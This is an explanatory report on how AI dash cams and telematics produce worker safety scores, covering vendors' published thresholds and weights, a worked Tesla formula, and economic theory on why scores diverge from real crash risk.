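# AI safety scores for drivers and other workers: what they measure and how well they track risk

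## What worker safety scores are and who uses them

A worker safety score is a number or grade that uses recorded data to summarise how safely a worker appears to have behaved over some period, usually a few weeks. Employers mostly score people who drive for a living. The data come from telematics (speed, location and movement data that a vehicle or phone transmits) and increasingly from AI dash cams, which are vehicle cameras whose software recognises behaviour such as holding a phone and can warn the driver or report to a manager. Employers can use scores to decide which drivers get coaching, which is feedback from a supervisor or a program based on recorded events. Scores can also affect pay, discipline and insurance terms.

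### From a hard brake to a consequence

Suppose a car cuts in close ahead of a truck and the truck driver brakes hard. If the truck has equipment from Motive, a US maker of fleet cameras and tracking units, an accelerometer measures the deceleration. According to Motive's *Unsafe behaviors through Dashcam and Vehicle Gateway*, the system flags a "hard brake" event when braking exceeds a threshold, set between 0.34 and 0.56 g depending on the vehicle. Each flagged occurrence is called an event and may count in the score. The accelerometer reading can't distinguish a driver who was daydreaming from one who braked because another vehicle cut in.

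Video can show whether a driver braked hard because another car cut in. Motive's *Harsh Driving* explains that the company's staff review clips of hard brakes, but not of hard acceleration or cornering. A reviewer who sees another car cut in labels the clip "Lane Cutoff", and Motive tells its customers that this label often means the driver responded appropriately. The event still appears on the fleet manager's dashboard, where it opens a "coaching opportunity", and the driver may get automated feedback in an app. The event also counts toward the driver's safety score. *Understanding and Improving your Safety Score*, also from Motive, describes the score as a rating from 50 to 100, updated every Monday and based on events per 1,000 miles over the last four weeks. A driver who thinks the flag is wrong can add a comment, but only the fleet can dismiss the event. If a manager dismisses it within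 four weeks, it is removed from the score. After four weeks it no longer counts toward the current score, but it has already affected the earlier weekly scores.

Another vendor may score the same braking differently. Samsara, one of Motive's main competitors, sells an optional service in which its reviewers sort events within 24 hours. They may label the clip "Harsh Brake", dismiss it, or label it "Defensive Driving" if the driver reacted within two seconds to something unexpected. The "Defensive Driving" label cancels the negative one and adds points under Samsara's formula. The same braking can therefore lower a score, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on whether someone reviewed the clip and what they decided. According to Samsara's *Reviewing Safety Events in the Safety Inbox*, the service is available to fleets of 500 or more vehicles.

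Employers mostly decide how to use the score. Motive calculates it, but each company sets its own threshold for a driving bonus. Samsara advises customers never to decide hiring, firing, pay, routes or hours by a safety score alone, and to have a supervisor or other employee make those decisions, but customers may ignore this advice.

### Who uses the score

Drivers use the score to see which events lowered it and, where employers offer a bonus, to earn that bonus. Employers use it to decide whom to coach. In Transport Topics' *How AI Is Unlocking New Value From Onboard Cameras*, Mitchell Wagner, a business analyst at Alliance Industries, an Ohio manufacturer with a mixed fleet, says the system's data showed that one driver had more than 200 close-following alerts. After one conversation, the driver had one more incident. The company also uses the data in performance reviews and to choose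 safe drivers to reward.

Camera vendors use scores to sell their systems, and they use the reviewed events behind the scores to improve those systems. A Motive executive told Transport Topics that a team of more than 400 people labels the company's video and that the company uses the labels to train its models. Insurers use the data to offer discounts and advise fleets. Sentry Insurance, for instance, gives "a nominal discount" to trucking customers that share data from Motive systems, and its consultants help those customers tailor their coaching. Large companies use scores to compare the firms that carry their goods, as Amazon does with the contractors that run its delivery vans.

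Nick Saeger, Sentry's pricing executive, told the magazine that the insurer was getting closer to a reliable indicator linking particular driving behaviours to the likelihood of an accident, "but we're not quite there yet." This admission is more telling from an insurer than from most of the other parties, because an insurer can check the data against claims records and has a financial stake in the answer.

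The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research body, surveyed drivers, legal experts and insurers about cameras that face the driver. *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras* (Leslie, 2024) reports that drivers disliked punitive use of the footage, while legal experts thought some punitive use was necessary. Both groups favored less sensitive triggers, drivers because they wanted less annoyance and legal experts because a file full of false flags could help the other side in a lawsuit after a crash. ATRI advised fleets not to class false triggers as events.

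### From event recorders to AI dash cams

The first systems of this kind were event recorders, which saved data or video from the seconds around a sudden movement. Telematics then added a continuous record of speed and location, so speeding could be counted as well as sudden movements. Regulation later spurred adoption in US trucking, where many fleets installed cameras when the government began to require electronic logs of drivers' hours. In a survey reported in FreightWaves' *Smaller fleets resist dash cams despite their exoneration of drivers*, 40 percent of fleets had installed dash cams in the 20 months around the mandate.

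Drivers objected early, above all to cameras pointing inward. Fortune (2015) quoted one who compared them to cameras in the homes of executives at Swift, a large US carrier, and pointed out that most long-haul truckers sleep, eat and even shower in their cabs. Managers struggled with the amount of footage. Samsara (2017) announced a product that put every new harsh-driving event into one list, with video, for a manager to review and categorise.

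AI dash cams use software that classifies images, so they can flag behaviours that an accelerometer misses. Looking at a phone or following too closely, for example, produces no jolt until something goes wrong. The list of scorable behaviours has since grown to include seat belts, stop signs, yawning and smoking. Most recently, Lockridge (2026), in *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response*, reports that a camera vendor now uses software agents to automate the response to in-cab data, which the company describes as a shift to "systems that actively drive what should happen next."

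The best available count is of vehicles rather than scored workers. Berg Insight, a market research firm, estimates that fleets in North America had almost 7.6 million active video telematics systems in 2025, and fleets in Europe just over two million, according to Computer Weekly's *North America drives video telematics market to 22 million units by 2030*. The Trucker reported the firm's earlier figure for North America, 2.9 million in 2021, and its forecast of almost 6.3 million by 2026, which the 2025 estimate already exceeds. The number of scored drivers could be higher than these totals, since several drivers may share a vehicle and some fleets score drivers from telematics without a camera. It could also be lower, since some cameras see only the road and some fleets may record video without scoring anyone. Only a minority of US fleets use inward-facing cameras. Deeley Insurance's *Growing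 Acceptance of In-Cab Camera Technology* cites a 2025 trade survey in which 35 percent of fleets had dual-facing cameras, up from less than 25 percent in earlier years.

### Basic terms

Five terms recur in the evidence on these systems.

- Proxy: something measured in place of what is wanted. A fleet wants fewer crashes and counts hard brakes.
- False positive: a flag for behaviour that did not occur. The software flags a phone, and the driver is holding a sandwich.
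- Context error: a flag for behaviour that did occur but was safe, or that someone else caused. The hard brake after the cut-in is one.
- Precision: the share of a system's flags that are correct. If 92 of 100 phone flags show a phone, precision is 92 percent.
- Exposure: the amount and kind of driving over which events or crashes are counted. Ten hard brakes in a week of city deliveries and ten in a week on an empty motorway do not mean the same thing.

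Context errors are easy to confuse with false positives, but a test for false positives can miss them. The truck in the example really did brake hard, so a test that checks only whether the flagged behaviour took place would mark the flag as correct. A system could therefore have very high precision while blaming drivers for other people's driving. Precision also does not count incidents the system failed to flag. In Transport Topics' *AI Only In-Cab Monitoring Needs a Hand From Humans* (2025), Sean Ritchie, an executive at the fleet software company Solera, put false positives at 2 to 10 percent for even the best AI-only systems and said that such systems miss 30 percent of risky incidents. Ritchie was arguing for systems with human reviewers and gave no method for either number, so both are best read as one vendor's estimates.

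A driver's exposure depends on which roads they use as well as how far they drive. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, used data from cars running Google's Android Auto to measure how often drivers brake hard on different roads. In California the average was about 3 hard brakes per 1,000 miles on motorway-type roads and about 30 on local roads. At one short stretch near San Francisco, where traffic joining from one freeway crosses traffic leaving for another, the rate was more than 70 times the state's freeway average. A score that divides events by miles, as Motive's does, corrects for how far someone drives but not for whether their daily route runs through a merge like that one.

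### Why the scores count events instead of crashes

One driver has too few crashes for a crash count to make a useful safety score, even though crashes are what everyone wants to prevent. US trucks covered about 331 billion miles in 2022, according to the combined figures for single-unit and combination trucks in the *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025) from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US trucking regulator. In the same year, about 120,200 large trucks were in crashes that injured someone, according to FleetOwner's *Data reveals a rising trend in fatal accidents involving trucks*. That is about one truck in an injury crash for every 2.8 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Large Trucks* gives nearly the same rate for 2023, 35 trucks per 100 million miles.

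A trucker who drives 10,000 miles in four weeks has about a 1 in 280 chance of being in an injury crash at the average rate. For a driver with twice the average risk, the chance is about 1 in 140. About 996 of every 1,000 average drivers would finish the four weeks with no injury crash, as would about 993 of every 1,000 higher-risk drivers. A ranking based on crashes would therefore put nearly all of them in a tie, and the few at the bottom would mostly be ordinary drivers who happened to crash that month. Even after a full year at the same pace, about 95 percent of the average drivers and 91 percent of the higher-risk drivers would have had no injury crash.

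Counting minor crashes too helps, but not enough. FMCSA's *Commercial Driver Safety Risk Factors (CDSRF)* (2020) followed 20,753 truck drivers for up to three years. The carrier's own files, which include minor crashes as well as the serious ones in national records, listed 2,775 crashes, or about one for every seven or eight drivers. The carrier classed 1,438 of them as preventable. A score based on raw crash counts would therefore have a version of the cut-in problem, because nearly half the crashes it counted would be ones the carrier did not think its driver could have prevented.

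Hard brakes, by contrast, pile up quickly. At the motorway rate that Li and colleagues found, 10,000 miles would bring about 30 of them, enough to start telling drivers apart. Road-safety researchers made this trade long before employers did. In the 1980s the US highway authority published guidelines for judging the danger of a location by having observers count conflicts between road users, because conflicts are so much more common than crashes. Cai, Yazdi and colleagues (2021), in *The association between crashes and safety-critical events*, give the same reason for studying recorded events in trucking: "actual crashes are very rare." (A safety-critical event, in general use, is a crash, near-crash or lesser conflict found in recorded driving. For Cai and colleagues it meant four kinds of automatic alert, hard braking among them.)

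When a score uses a proxy for risk, someone has to show that the proxy tracks risk at the level being scored, such as individual drivers or stretches of road. Li and colleagues found that road segments with more hard braking also had more crashes. But a dangerous junction makes both careful and careless drivers brake hard, so this finding about roads does not by itself justify ranking the drivers who use them.

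### Scoring outside vehicles

Other workplaces use the same design. A sensor worn on a warehouse worker's back or belt can count bends beyond a set angle, as a stand-in for the risk of a back injury, and a camera on a building site can flag a missing helmet or a person too close to a machine. The same errors occur too, such as the context error of counting a deep bend to tie a shoelace. In *Digital Surveillance* (September 2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reviewed 122 studies of workplace monitoring. Thirteen found that monitoring can lower the risk of injury, including one on wristbands that identify unsafe behaviour by construction workers, and four found that it raised the risk. These counts combine many kinds of tool and don't reflect the size of the effects. The purpose of the monitoring seems to matter, because several people GAO interviewed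 linked the added injuries to employers who monitor output and push workers to move faster. In *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025), the think tank ITIF complains that GAO's earlier work on the subject buried the safety benefits under "alarmist framing".

### Who has checked the scores independently

Most of the evidence is about driving, partly because crashes leave police, insurance and company records and partly because researchers were filming drivers years before scores became common. *Prevalence and Risk Associated with Risky Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Behavior*, for example, draws on more than 15,000 driving events from three naturalistic studies, in which cameras and sensors record people on their ordinary trips. Researchers can use this footage to judge whether the driver was at fault, which an accelerometer cannot show. In a study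 of high-risk truck drivers, the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence (2011) calculated separate rates per mile for events that were the driver's fault and events that were not.

Most of this work tests the components of a score, for example by checking whether hard braking goes with crashes. Commercial scores have had less outside scrutiny, and they are hard to evaluate because they can vary between fleets. Motive's *Safety Score* lets each fleet change the weights and thresholds, so two drivers with the same score at different companies may have driven quite differently. Claims about results often come from the companies involved. In a typical example, Fortune reported that accidents fell 22 percent at Bozzuto's, a food distributor, in its first two years with driver cameras. That figure compares a single company before and after, with no comparison group. ATRI has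 been collecting before-and-after safety data from fleets that adopted in-cab monitoring, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams*. That should at least provide evidence from more than one fleet, although ATRI belongs to the industry that buys the cameras.

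## Published scoring rules: what earns and loses points

A safety score is based on events, which the system records when speed, force or time passes a threshold. Vendors set different thresholds, so the same driving can trigger an event in one company's truck but not in another's.

### Thresholds

Vendors measure following distance in seconds, meaning the time a truck would need to reach the spot where the vehicle ahead is now. At 60 mph, one second is 88 feet. *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023) reports track tests of three vendors' cameras and lists the rules the vendors used at the time. Motive paid for the study, and its camera gave the most alerts for close following. Motive flagged a driver who stayed within 1.0 second of the vehicle ahead for 10 seconds at more than 35 mph. Samsara used the same gap and speed but waited 15 seconds.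 Lytx, another large camera vendor, flagged a driver who stayed within 1.5 seconds for 4 seconds at more than 25 mph. A trucker who drove 0.9 seconds behind a car for 12 seconds at 50 mph would have been flagged under Motive's and Lytx's rules but not Samsara's. At a gap of 1.3 seconds, only Lytx's rule would have flagged the trucker.

Motive has since loosened its rule. Motive's *Safety Events* lists the current default as a gap of 0.7 seconds, held for 15 seconds above 35 mph. Samsara still uses 1.0 second for 15 seconds. A driver who spends 20 seconds at 60 mph, 80 feet behind a van, has a gap of about 0.9 seconds. Samsara would record this as an event, as Motive would have under its 2023 rule, but Motive's current default would not flag it. A fleet that kept Motive's defaults throughout could see its close-following events fall because of the rule change alone.

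Motive has a stricter rule than Samsara for looking away from the road. It flags a driver who looks down for 5 seconds at 25 mph or more, while Samsara's default threshold is 9 seconds. A driver who reads a delivery sheet for 7 seconds at 60 mph covers more than 600 feet, and only Motive's rule would flag it.

The limits are also much looser than what safety trainers recommend. *What this Lytx alert means*, a help page from a company that uses Lytx cameras, tells drivers to stay at least 4 seconds back in ideal conditions. A driver who stays 2 seconds back all day would trigger no event under any of the rules above. According to the same page, an event requires three audible alerts within two minutes, so a driver who backs off after the first alert avoids an event. Looser limits do spare drivers many alerts, and the drivers in ATRI's survey wanted fewer.

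Some rules also cap the number of events. Motive records at most two seat-belt events per vehicle per day, so a driver who never buckles up can have the same daily count as one who forgot twice. Samsara uploads at most 5 close-following events per hour and 10 per day from each camera. Its manual does not specify whether detections beyond these limits still lower the score.

Motive's *Configurable options in Unsafe Behavior Detection Safety Settings* lists five presets that fleets can choose from for most behaviours. The default for speeding is 6 mph over the limit for one minute, and the loosest preset is 25 mph over. For phone use, the presets range from a minimum speed of 25 mph to one of 55 mph, and at the 55 mph setting a driver could text while driving through a town without triggering an event. Motive warns customers that looser settings inflate the score. If a fleet stops recording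 a behaviour, every driver gets full marks for it.

### Weights

Weights set how much each behaviour can lower the score. For a camera that films both the road and the driver, Motive's default weights are 10 for phone use, 9 for close following, 7 for stop signs, 6 each for speeding and seat belts, 5 for distraction, 4 for hard braking, 2 for hard cornering and 1 for hard acceleration. The weights add up to 50 and Motive's scale runs from 50 to 100, so each weight seems to be the most points a driver can lose for that behaviour. If so, a driver who held a phone all day but did everything else perfectly would score 90. That would count as "Excellent" if the fleet used Motive's option to split the scale into three equal bands.

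Motive publishes the table that converts event rates into lost points only in its customers' dashboard, so an outsider can't work out how many points a driver loses for one more phone event.

A road-facing camera can't record phone or seat belt use. For trucks with only that camera, Motive spreads the 50 points over the six remaining behaviours, which raises hard braking from 4 points to 6 and close following from 9 to 15. A driver who changes trucks can therefore get a different score for the same driving.

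Samsara publishes its formula but not the default weights. It bases the weights on data from fleets with a mix of vehicles and says they reflect how severe and how frequent each behaviour typically is, but doesn't show how it combines the two. A fleet can recalculate the weights from its own data or set them by hand. It can also turn on multipliers that increase the penalty for an event in certain conditions, such as heavy traffic or bad weather. The standard settings add 5, 15 or 25 percent, and a custom setting can double the penalty. A larger penalty makes sense for tailgating in the rain but is harder to justify for a hard brake in dense traffic, where other people cause more of the braking.

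A change in scoring weights can lower a driver's past scores without any new driving. Samsara recalculates old scores unless the fleet has chosen to preserve them, and Motive applies new weights up to a year back.

### Dividing by miles or hours

Motive divides every event count by miles driven. Samsara divides close following and automatically detected inattention by driving time, measures speeding as a share of driving time, and divides the rest by miles. This difference matters most for people whose jobs involve driving slowly.

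Suppose one driver covers 500 miles a week on local roads and another covers 2,000 miles on motorways, each in 40 hours. At the average rates that Li and colleagues found in California, the local driver would brake hard about 15 times and the motorway driver about 6 times. The local driver's rate is ten times as high per 1,000 miles (30 against 3), but only two and a half times as high per hour. Both drivers are average for the roads they use, so both gaps come from the work, and scoring by the hour instead of by the mile reduces the unfairness without removing it.

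A score calculated over a rolling window can fall after a week in which the driver didn't drive. Motive's *Understanding Safety Score Drops* describes a driver with 150 hard brakes in 3,000 miles over four weeks, a rate of 50 per 1,000 miles. The driver then takes a week off. The week that drops out of the window had no hard brakes, so the count stays at 150 while the mileage falls to 2,500, and the rate rises to 60 per 1,000 miles.

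### Credit for good driving

Most of these rules only subtract points, but Samsara's "Defensive Driving" label is an exception. Rewards for good driving are central to the score from Netradyne, a camera vendor. Netradyne's *The GreenZone Score* (2023) describes a number from 1 to 1,000 that combines everyday driving, alerts for risky behaviour, and these rewards, called "DriverStars". According to *Driveri GreenZone Score*, a manual from the reseller GPS Insight, complete stops at stop signs raise the stop-sign part of the score once the driver has encountered a minimum number of signs.

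This fixes a weakness in counting faults. A driver who rolls through two of 200 stop signs is more careful than one who rolls through two of four, but both could have the same number of violations per 1,000 miles.

Managers also have some discretion over credit. School Transportation News' *Netradyne Introduces GreenZone Score Enhancement to Boost Driver Advocacy and Safety* reports that the camera awards stars for actions such as making room for a vehicle on the shoulder, and that safety managers can award them too. A manager who awards stars generously may make a fleet look safer.

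Netradyne's *What is your GreenZone® Score?* says customers can "easily explain" the score, but none of these documents gives the weights or the minimum number of events for each part. GPS Insight's notes on an earlier revision give the most detail. That revision capped the daily bonus from stars at 50 points, stopped penalising drivers when another vehicle cut in ahead, and rescaled the results so that most drivers would score between 600 and 1,000. In a sample of 2,100 drivers, 72 percent saw their monthly score rise without having to drive differently. Netradyne says one customer, Shah Trucking, rewarded drivers who scored 850 or more, and a rescaling like this could lift some drivers above such a threshold.

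### One formula worked in full

Fleet vendors rarely publish enough for an outsider to compute a score, but Tesla does for the score it gives owners of its cars. Tesla uses this score to set monthly insurance premiums outside California. The formula is a detailed example of what a score can reward, but because it is for consumers, it doesn't show how any employer scores its drivers.

The current version, 3.0, appears in Tesla's *Safety Score*. It predicts the number of collisions per million miles (coefficients rounded here):

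Predicted collisions = 0.3278 × 1.2590^B × 1.0078^T × 1.0019^F × 1.1810^D × 1.0301^N × 1.0398^S × 1.0110^U

- B is hard braking, T aggressive turning, F unsafe following, N late-night driving, S excessive speeding and U driving unbuckled, all in percent.
- D is 1 if the car shut off its self-driving features because the driver ignored repeated warnings, and 0 otherwise.

Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* defines the percentages for version 2.2. Hard braking is the time spent slowing at more than 0.3 g as a share of the time spent slowing at more than 0.1 g, so extra gentle braking lowers the percentage. Unsafe following, measured at 50 mph or more, is the time spent less than 1 second behind another vehicle as a share of the time spent less than 3 seconds behind one. Late-night driving covers 11 p.m. to 4 a.m., and the later hours count for more.

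Two hypothetical drivers both brake hard 1 percent of the time. The day driver never drives late at night but has an unsafe following figure of 60 percent. The night driver never follows too closely but has a late-night figure of 10 percent, which under the hourly weights of version 2.2 means one hour between 3 and 4 a.m. in every ten hours of driving. Every other factor is zero for both.

| Step | Day driver | Night driver |
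|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.3278 | 0.3278 |
| Hard braking, 1%: multiply by 1.2590 | 0.4127 | 0.4127 |
| Unsafe following, 60%: multiply by 1.1201 | 0.4623 | does not apply |
| Late-night driving, 10%: multiply by 1.3457 | does not apply | 0.5554 |
| Score: 118.828 − 57.436 × rate | 92.3 | 86.9 |

The daytime tailgater scores more than five points higher than the night driver, but the difference in predicted risk is small. If 1,000 people drove like each of them for 15,000 miles a year, the formula would predict about seven collisions among the tailgaters and eight among the night drivers.

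One percentage point of hard braking multiplies the predicted rate by 1.26, while following too closely 100 percent of the time would multiply it by only 1.21. People who tailgate probably brake hard more often, so in a statistical model that includes both behaviours, the hard-braking coefficient can reflect much of the danger of tailgating. Coefficients like these are therefore a poor guide to which habit a driver should fix first.

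The score also depends on the version, and Tesla has customers on different versions at the same time. With the same percentages, the two drivers would score 89.9 and 84.5 under version 2.2, about two and a half points less than under version 3.0.

Tesla's own driver-assistance system also has a large effect on the score. Every mile driven with FSD (Supervised), which steers and brakes while the driver watches, counts as 100. If the night driver used it for half of all miles, the combined score would be 93.5, higher than the tailgater's. In some states that combined score lowers the premium. Tesla sells the system, computes the score and gives the system's miles full marks. That may be justified if those miles are safer, but the score can't provide evidence that they are, because it gives them all 100 automatically.

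### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to set weights is by judgement. A fleet manager who moves Motive's slider for phone use from 10 to 20 is setting a priority, and the score then measures how well drivers follow it. This can be a good basis for coaching. Motive also says its default weights are designed to make the score "a reliable indicator" of a driver's collision risk, but its manual doesn't explain how the company chose them.

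Another approach treats unusual driving as unsafe. *Application of Outlier Detection for Volvo Trucks Safety Scoring* (Aloysius and Gandhi, 2024), a master's thesis written at Volvo, used data from moments when a truck's collision-warning system had started to brake. Software grouped similar braking patterns, and Aloysius and Gandhi labelled one pattern the safest. Drivers lost points according to how far their braking curve lay from that pattern, how often it crossed it, and how much the intensity differed. Aloysius and Gandhi added scores for risk level and for the collision warnings, and used image recognition to check whether the vehicle ahead had braked, which addresses the cut-in problem directly.

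This score is built from braking, warnings and video rather than crash records. A high score means that a driver's emergency braking resembled the chosen pattern, which may or may not prevent crashes. Unusual driving is weak evidence of either safety or risk, because the careful driver is the outlier in a fleet where most people tailgate. The paper also cautions that a new extract of data could shift the results somewhat, and that the image recognition, trained on a limited number of pictures, might fail on new video.

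The third option is to fit the weights to crashes or claims. Tesla says it derived its formula by statistical modelling of more than 26.5 billion miles of driving. The result is a predicted collision rate, which could be checked against actual collisions, but Tesla's page reports no such check. The formula also describes people driving Teslas, and there is little reason to expect the same coefficients to hold for a delivery van. Geotab, a telematics company, shows fleets a similar number, the probability that a vehicle will have a collision over the next 100,000 miles or kilometres. Netradyne's weights also draw on crash data, according to GPS Insight, which reported that drivers scoring 700 were almost three times as likely to be in a preventable crash as drivers scoring 950.

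A score based on crash data isn't necessarily meaningful. *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used records of 23,194 US crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. A model also needs examples of safe driving, which crash records don't contain, so the researchers made them by editing copies of the records, changing most to daylight, good weather and dry roads. They then trained a model to tell the originals from the edited copies, which it did correctly 75.8 percent of the time. The score is the model's estimated probability of "safe", multiplied by 100.

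Such a model largely learns the edits. It will treat darkness as dangerous partly because the edits made the safe examples less dark. Its inputs also include the worst injury to a pedestrian or cyclist, which is known only after a crash. A score of 75 can't mean a 75 percent chance of getting home safely, because half of the training records were crashes, while real trips almost never end in one.

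The paper reports that the model gave too little importance to road surface, and attributes this to how the safe examples were made. It corrects for this with penalties based on published research and its own analysis: 15 percent for a wet road, 10 percent for rain, 25 percent for an unlit road in the dark, 10 percent for night driving, and 5 percent more when conditions like these coincide. Multiplied together, these reductions turn a raw score of 80 into 39, which falls in the paper's "High" risk level, though the driver may have done nothing wrong. The final score is a rating of the conditions, partly set by hand, so an employer who used it to rank workers would mostly be comparing the conditions they worked in.

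### Risks the scores leave out

Fleet scores mostly count what a camera or a motion sensor can detect. Neither Motive's default weights nor the categories in Samsara's formula include how long a driver slept, how tight the delivery schedule is or whether the tyres are worn. A truck with weak brakes might even produce fewer hard-brake events, because it can't slow down as sharply.

Motive's fatigue detection combines yawning, eye rubbing, swerving and brief lapses into sleep, and reviewers check each event before the fleet sees it. These events currently don't affect the score. Leaving them out may make sense, because a driver who loses points for yawning has a reason to hide tiredness from the camera. But it also means an exhausted driver can keep a high score until the exhaustion leads to an event that does count.

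Schedules affect the score only through how they change driving. If a dispatcher allows too little time for a route, the driver may speed and brake hard to keep up, and the system counts both against the driver. Scores account for routes slightly better, through options such as Samsara's multipliers for road type and traffic. Aloysius and Gandhi noted that Volvo's existing safety reports gave fleet managers no information about traffic density or changing road conditions.

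Late-night driving is one of the few such risks that Tesla includes, and it shows how adding them can make a score harder to interpret. Tesla says its premiums depend on "actual driving behaviors, not factors outside of the control of drivers", but many people drive at 3 a.m. because their employer assigned them that shift. This hardly matters to an insurer, because night miles are riskier whoever chose them. But a manager deciding whom to coach needs to know how well each person drives on their assigned shift, and the night driver's 86.9 combines how well they drive with the risk of the shift itself.

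## Theory: why a score and the real risk come apart

A score that leaves out sleep, schedules and tyres could still be useful if drivers behaved the same whether or not anyone counted their hard brakes. But once an employer ties a bonus or penalty to the score, drivers have a reason to change whatever it measures, by safe or unsafe means. Economists studied this problem in schools and factories long before AI dash cams existed, and computer scientists have since studied it in credit scoring, spam filtering and AI training.

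### Rewarding the part of a job that an employer can measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

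In the model, a worker splits effort among several activities, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t), and the employer gains B(t). The employer doesn't see the effort, only signals x = μ(t) + ε, where ε is random error. Pay is a fixed amount plus a bonus at rate α for each signal. The best bonus rates solve this problem:

- Maximise B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα
- subject to the worker choosing t to maximise αᵀμ(t) − C(t)

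The term r measures how much the worker dislikes risk and Σ describes the random errors, so the last term of the first line is the cost of letting pay depend on luck. The employer's benefit, B(t), doesn't appear in the second line because the worker responds only to pay and personal costs. When each signal measures one activity, the worker does more of that activity until the extra cost equals the bonus rate.

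Take a truck driver with two duties: braking smoothly, which the employer counts, and inspecting the tyres and brakes before setting off, which the employer can't see. For this case, the best bonus rate for smooth braking is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of smooth braking, and B₂ is the value of an extra unit of inspection. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much inspection the driver drops for each extra unit of smooth braking. The top of the fraction is the value of the extra smooth braking minus the value of the inspection it displaces. If a unit of either duty is worth $10, and the driver drops half a unit of inspection for each extra unit of smooth braking, the top is $5. If inspection is worth $20 a unit, the top is zero. At $30, the formula gives a negative bonus, which would pay the driver for braking hard. Drivers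 could easily do that on purpose, so the sensible bonus is again zero.

The denominator grows with σ₁², the amount of luck in the measure. Hard-brake counts depend heavily on luck, because other drivers cut in and some routes run through bad merges. If a driver dislikes unpredictable pay, that luck is a reason to keep the bonus small, even if the bonus wouldn't lead the driver to neglect other duties.

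Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when the worker can move effort freely between the measured and unmeasured activities and the job is worthless if the unmeasured one gets no effort. Any bonus then draws all the effort into the measured activity. They assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus. In this extreme version of the model, a driver on a fixed wage still inspects the tyres, but a bonus for smooth braking would end the inspections.

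Driving is less extreme because some duties help each other. A driver who looks further ahead brakes more smoothly and also notices cyclists sooner. C₁₂ is then negative, and the formula gives a larger bonus instead of a smaller one. Weak incentives are therefore easiest to justify when unscored duties, such as inspections, take time away from scored ones, and hardest to justify when both depend on watching the road.

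An employer can also encourage an activity by paying less for whatever competes with it. A company that pays by the delivery rewards hurrying. If it switched to hourly pay, careful driving would cost drivers less in lost earnings, and the company wouldn't need to score anything.

### Four kinds of measurement failure

Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the phrase covers several different failures. They describe a regulator who wants some goal but can act only on a metric, and they name four ways in which the two can separate. A fleet manager who wants fewer crashes and has only a score could meet all four:

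- Regressional: picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest drivers. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the spread of scores, a driver who scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better than average.
- Extremal: the relationship breaks down at extreme values. Among drivers with 2 to 10 hard brakes per 1,000 miles, those with fewer may crash less. A driver who gets down to zero may have stopped braking hard even when a child runs into the road.
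- Causal: the manager changes the metric without changing what made it informative. Experienced drivers may brake gently because they see trouble early. Training new drivers to press the pedal gently would copy the braking but not the foresight.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals responds to the metric. The manager pays a bonus for few hard brakes, and a driver earns it by going through amber lights.

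These failures need different remedies. Averaging scores over more weeks reduces the effect of luck, but doesn't correct for a driver who has learned to game the scoring rule. Regressional and extremal failures can occur even when the manager only uses scores to select drivers and nobody changes how they drive.

Chasing a score does not always make things worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. A score that is usually off by a little may stop being useful without doing harm. But if a few driving habits are very dangerous and barely affect the score, pushing for higher scores could favour those habits.

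### Gaming and improvement

A safety score is supposed to change how people drive, but the usual computer science model of adversarial failure starts with a score that is not meant to change behavior. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school used this in admissions, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

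Their model is a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and may then change the features it uses. The Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so someone who would be rejected gains 2 by getting accepted and will change features only if doing so costs less than 2. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for people's original features.

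Suppose a fleet wants to pay a $50 bonus to drivers who would naturally have no more than 5 hard brakes a week, and avoiding each hard brake costs a driver $20 in time and trouble. If the company sets the limit at 5, drivers who would naturally have 6 or 7 will cut down to collect the bonus. If it sets the limit at 3, a driver with 5 will spend $40 to qualify, but a driver with 6 would have to spend $60 and won't bother. The stricter limit picks out the right drivers, though some of them have to spend most of the bonus to qualify. This result depends on every driver facing the same cost. If some drivers can avoid a hard brake for $5, a low count may only show that they could game the score at less cost.

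Hardt and colleagues point out that secrecy is an unreliable alternative, because rules leak and people can work them out from the decisions. Still, many drivers probably have only a rough idea of how their score works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* studies people in this position, who may not know the rule, may not know which actions cause the outcome, or may know neither.

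The game's bigger limitation for safety scores is that it treats every change in behavior as gaming. Under its assumptions, a driver who goes from 7 hard brakes to 5 by leaving more space has distorted the Jury's measurement, even though the driver did what the company wanted.

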